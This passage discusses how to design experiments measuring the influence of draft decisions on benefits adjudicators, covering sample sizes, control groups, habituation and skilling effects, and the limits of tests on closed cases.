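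The correction is exact only if each adjudicator gets drafts of one kind. When everyone gets some drafts of each kind, a generous adjudicator is generous in both groups, so 400 per group could be nearly enough. The larger number is still a sensible target because adjudicators will differ in how readily they follow drafts.

The researchers could also test whether adjudicators notice omissions in the same experiment. They could omit a relevant fact, such as the length of the drive to school, from a random half of the drafts on each side.

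Adding a no-draft group would help to interpret the results, but the experiment could need many more decisions. If results with the two drafts are 10 points apart, each may be only 5 points from the no-draft group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many decisions. The no-draft group should be made up of separate adjudicators, rather than the same ones working without drafts on some files. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to a decision aid the more often they see it. If that assumption is right, an experiment that gives adjudicators drafts for only half of their files would understate how much drafts influence decisions in an office that provides them for every file.

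One session with ten files can't show what happens over months. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They split a tool's total effect into an immediate effect on people seeing it for the first time and a habituation effect, the further change among people who have used it all along. If drafts raised the share of claims denied by 6 percentage points at first and by 10 after six months, the habituation effect would be 4 points. They also define a skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it.

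To measure all of these, they propose giving the tool to some people throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest gain or lose it at staggered dates. An agency could do this with live cases, because it would randomise only who gets the tool and when. It shouldn't randomise the draft's disposition in live cases, since that would mean deliberately using wrong drafts for some claimants. It could instead repeat the closed-case test every few months with the same adjudicators and new files to see whether the draft effect grows.

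Closed cases also have a weakness, because participants know that nobody will lose benefits. They may check less carefully than usual, or more carefully because researchers are watching.
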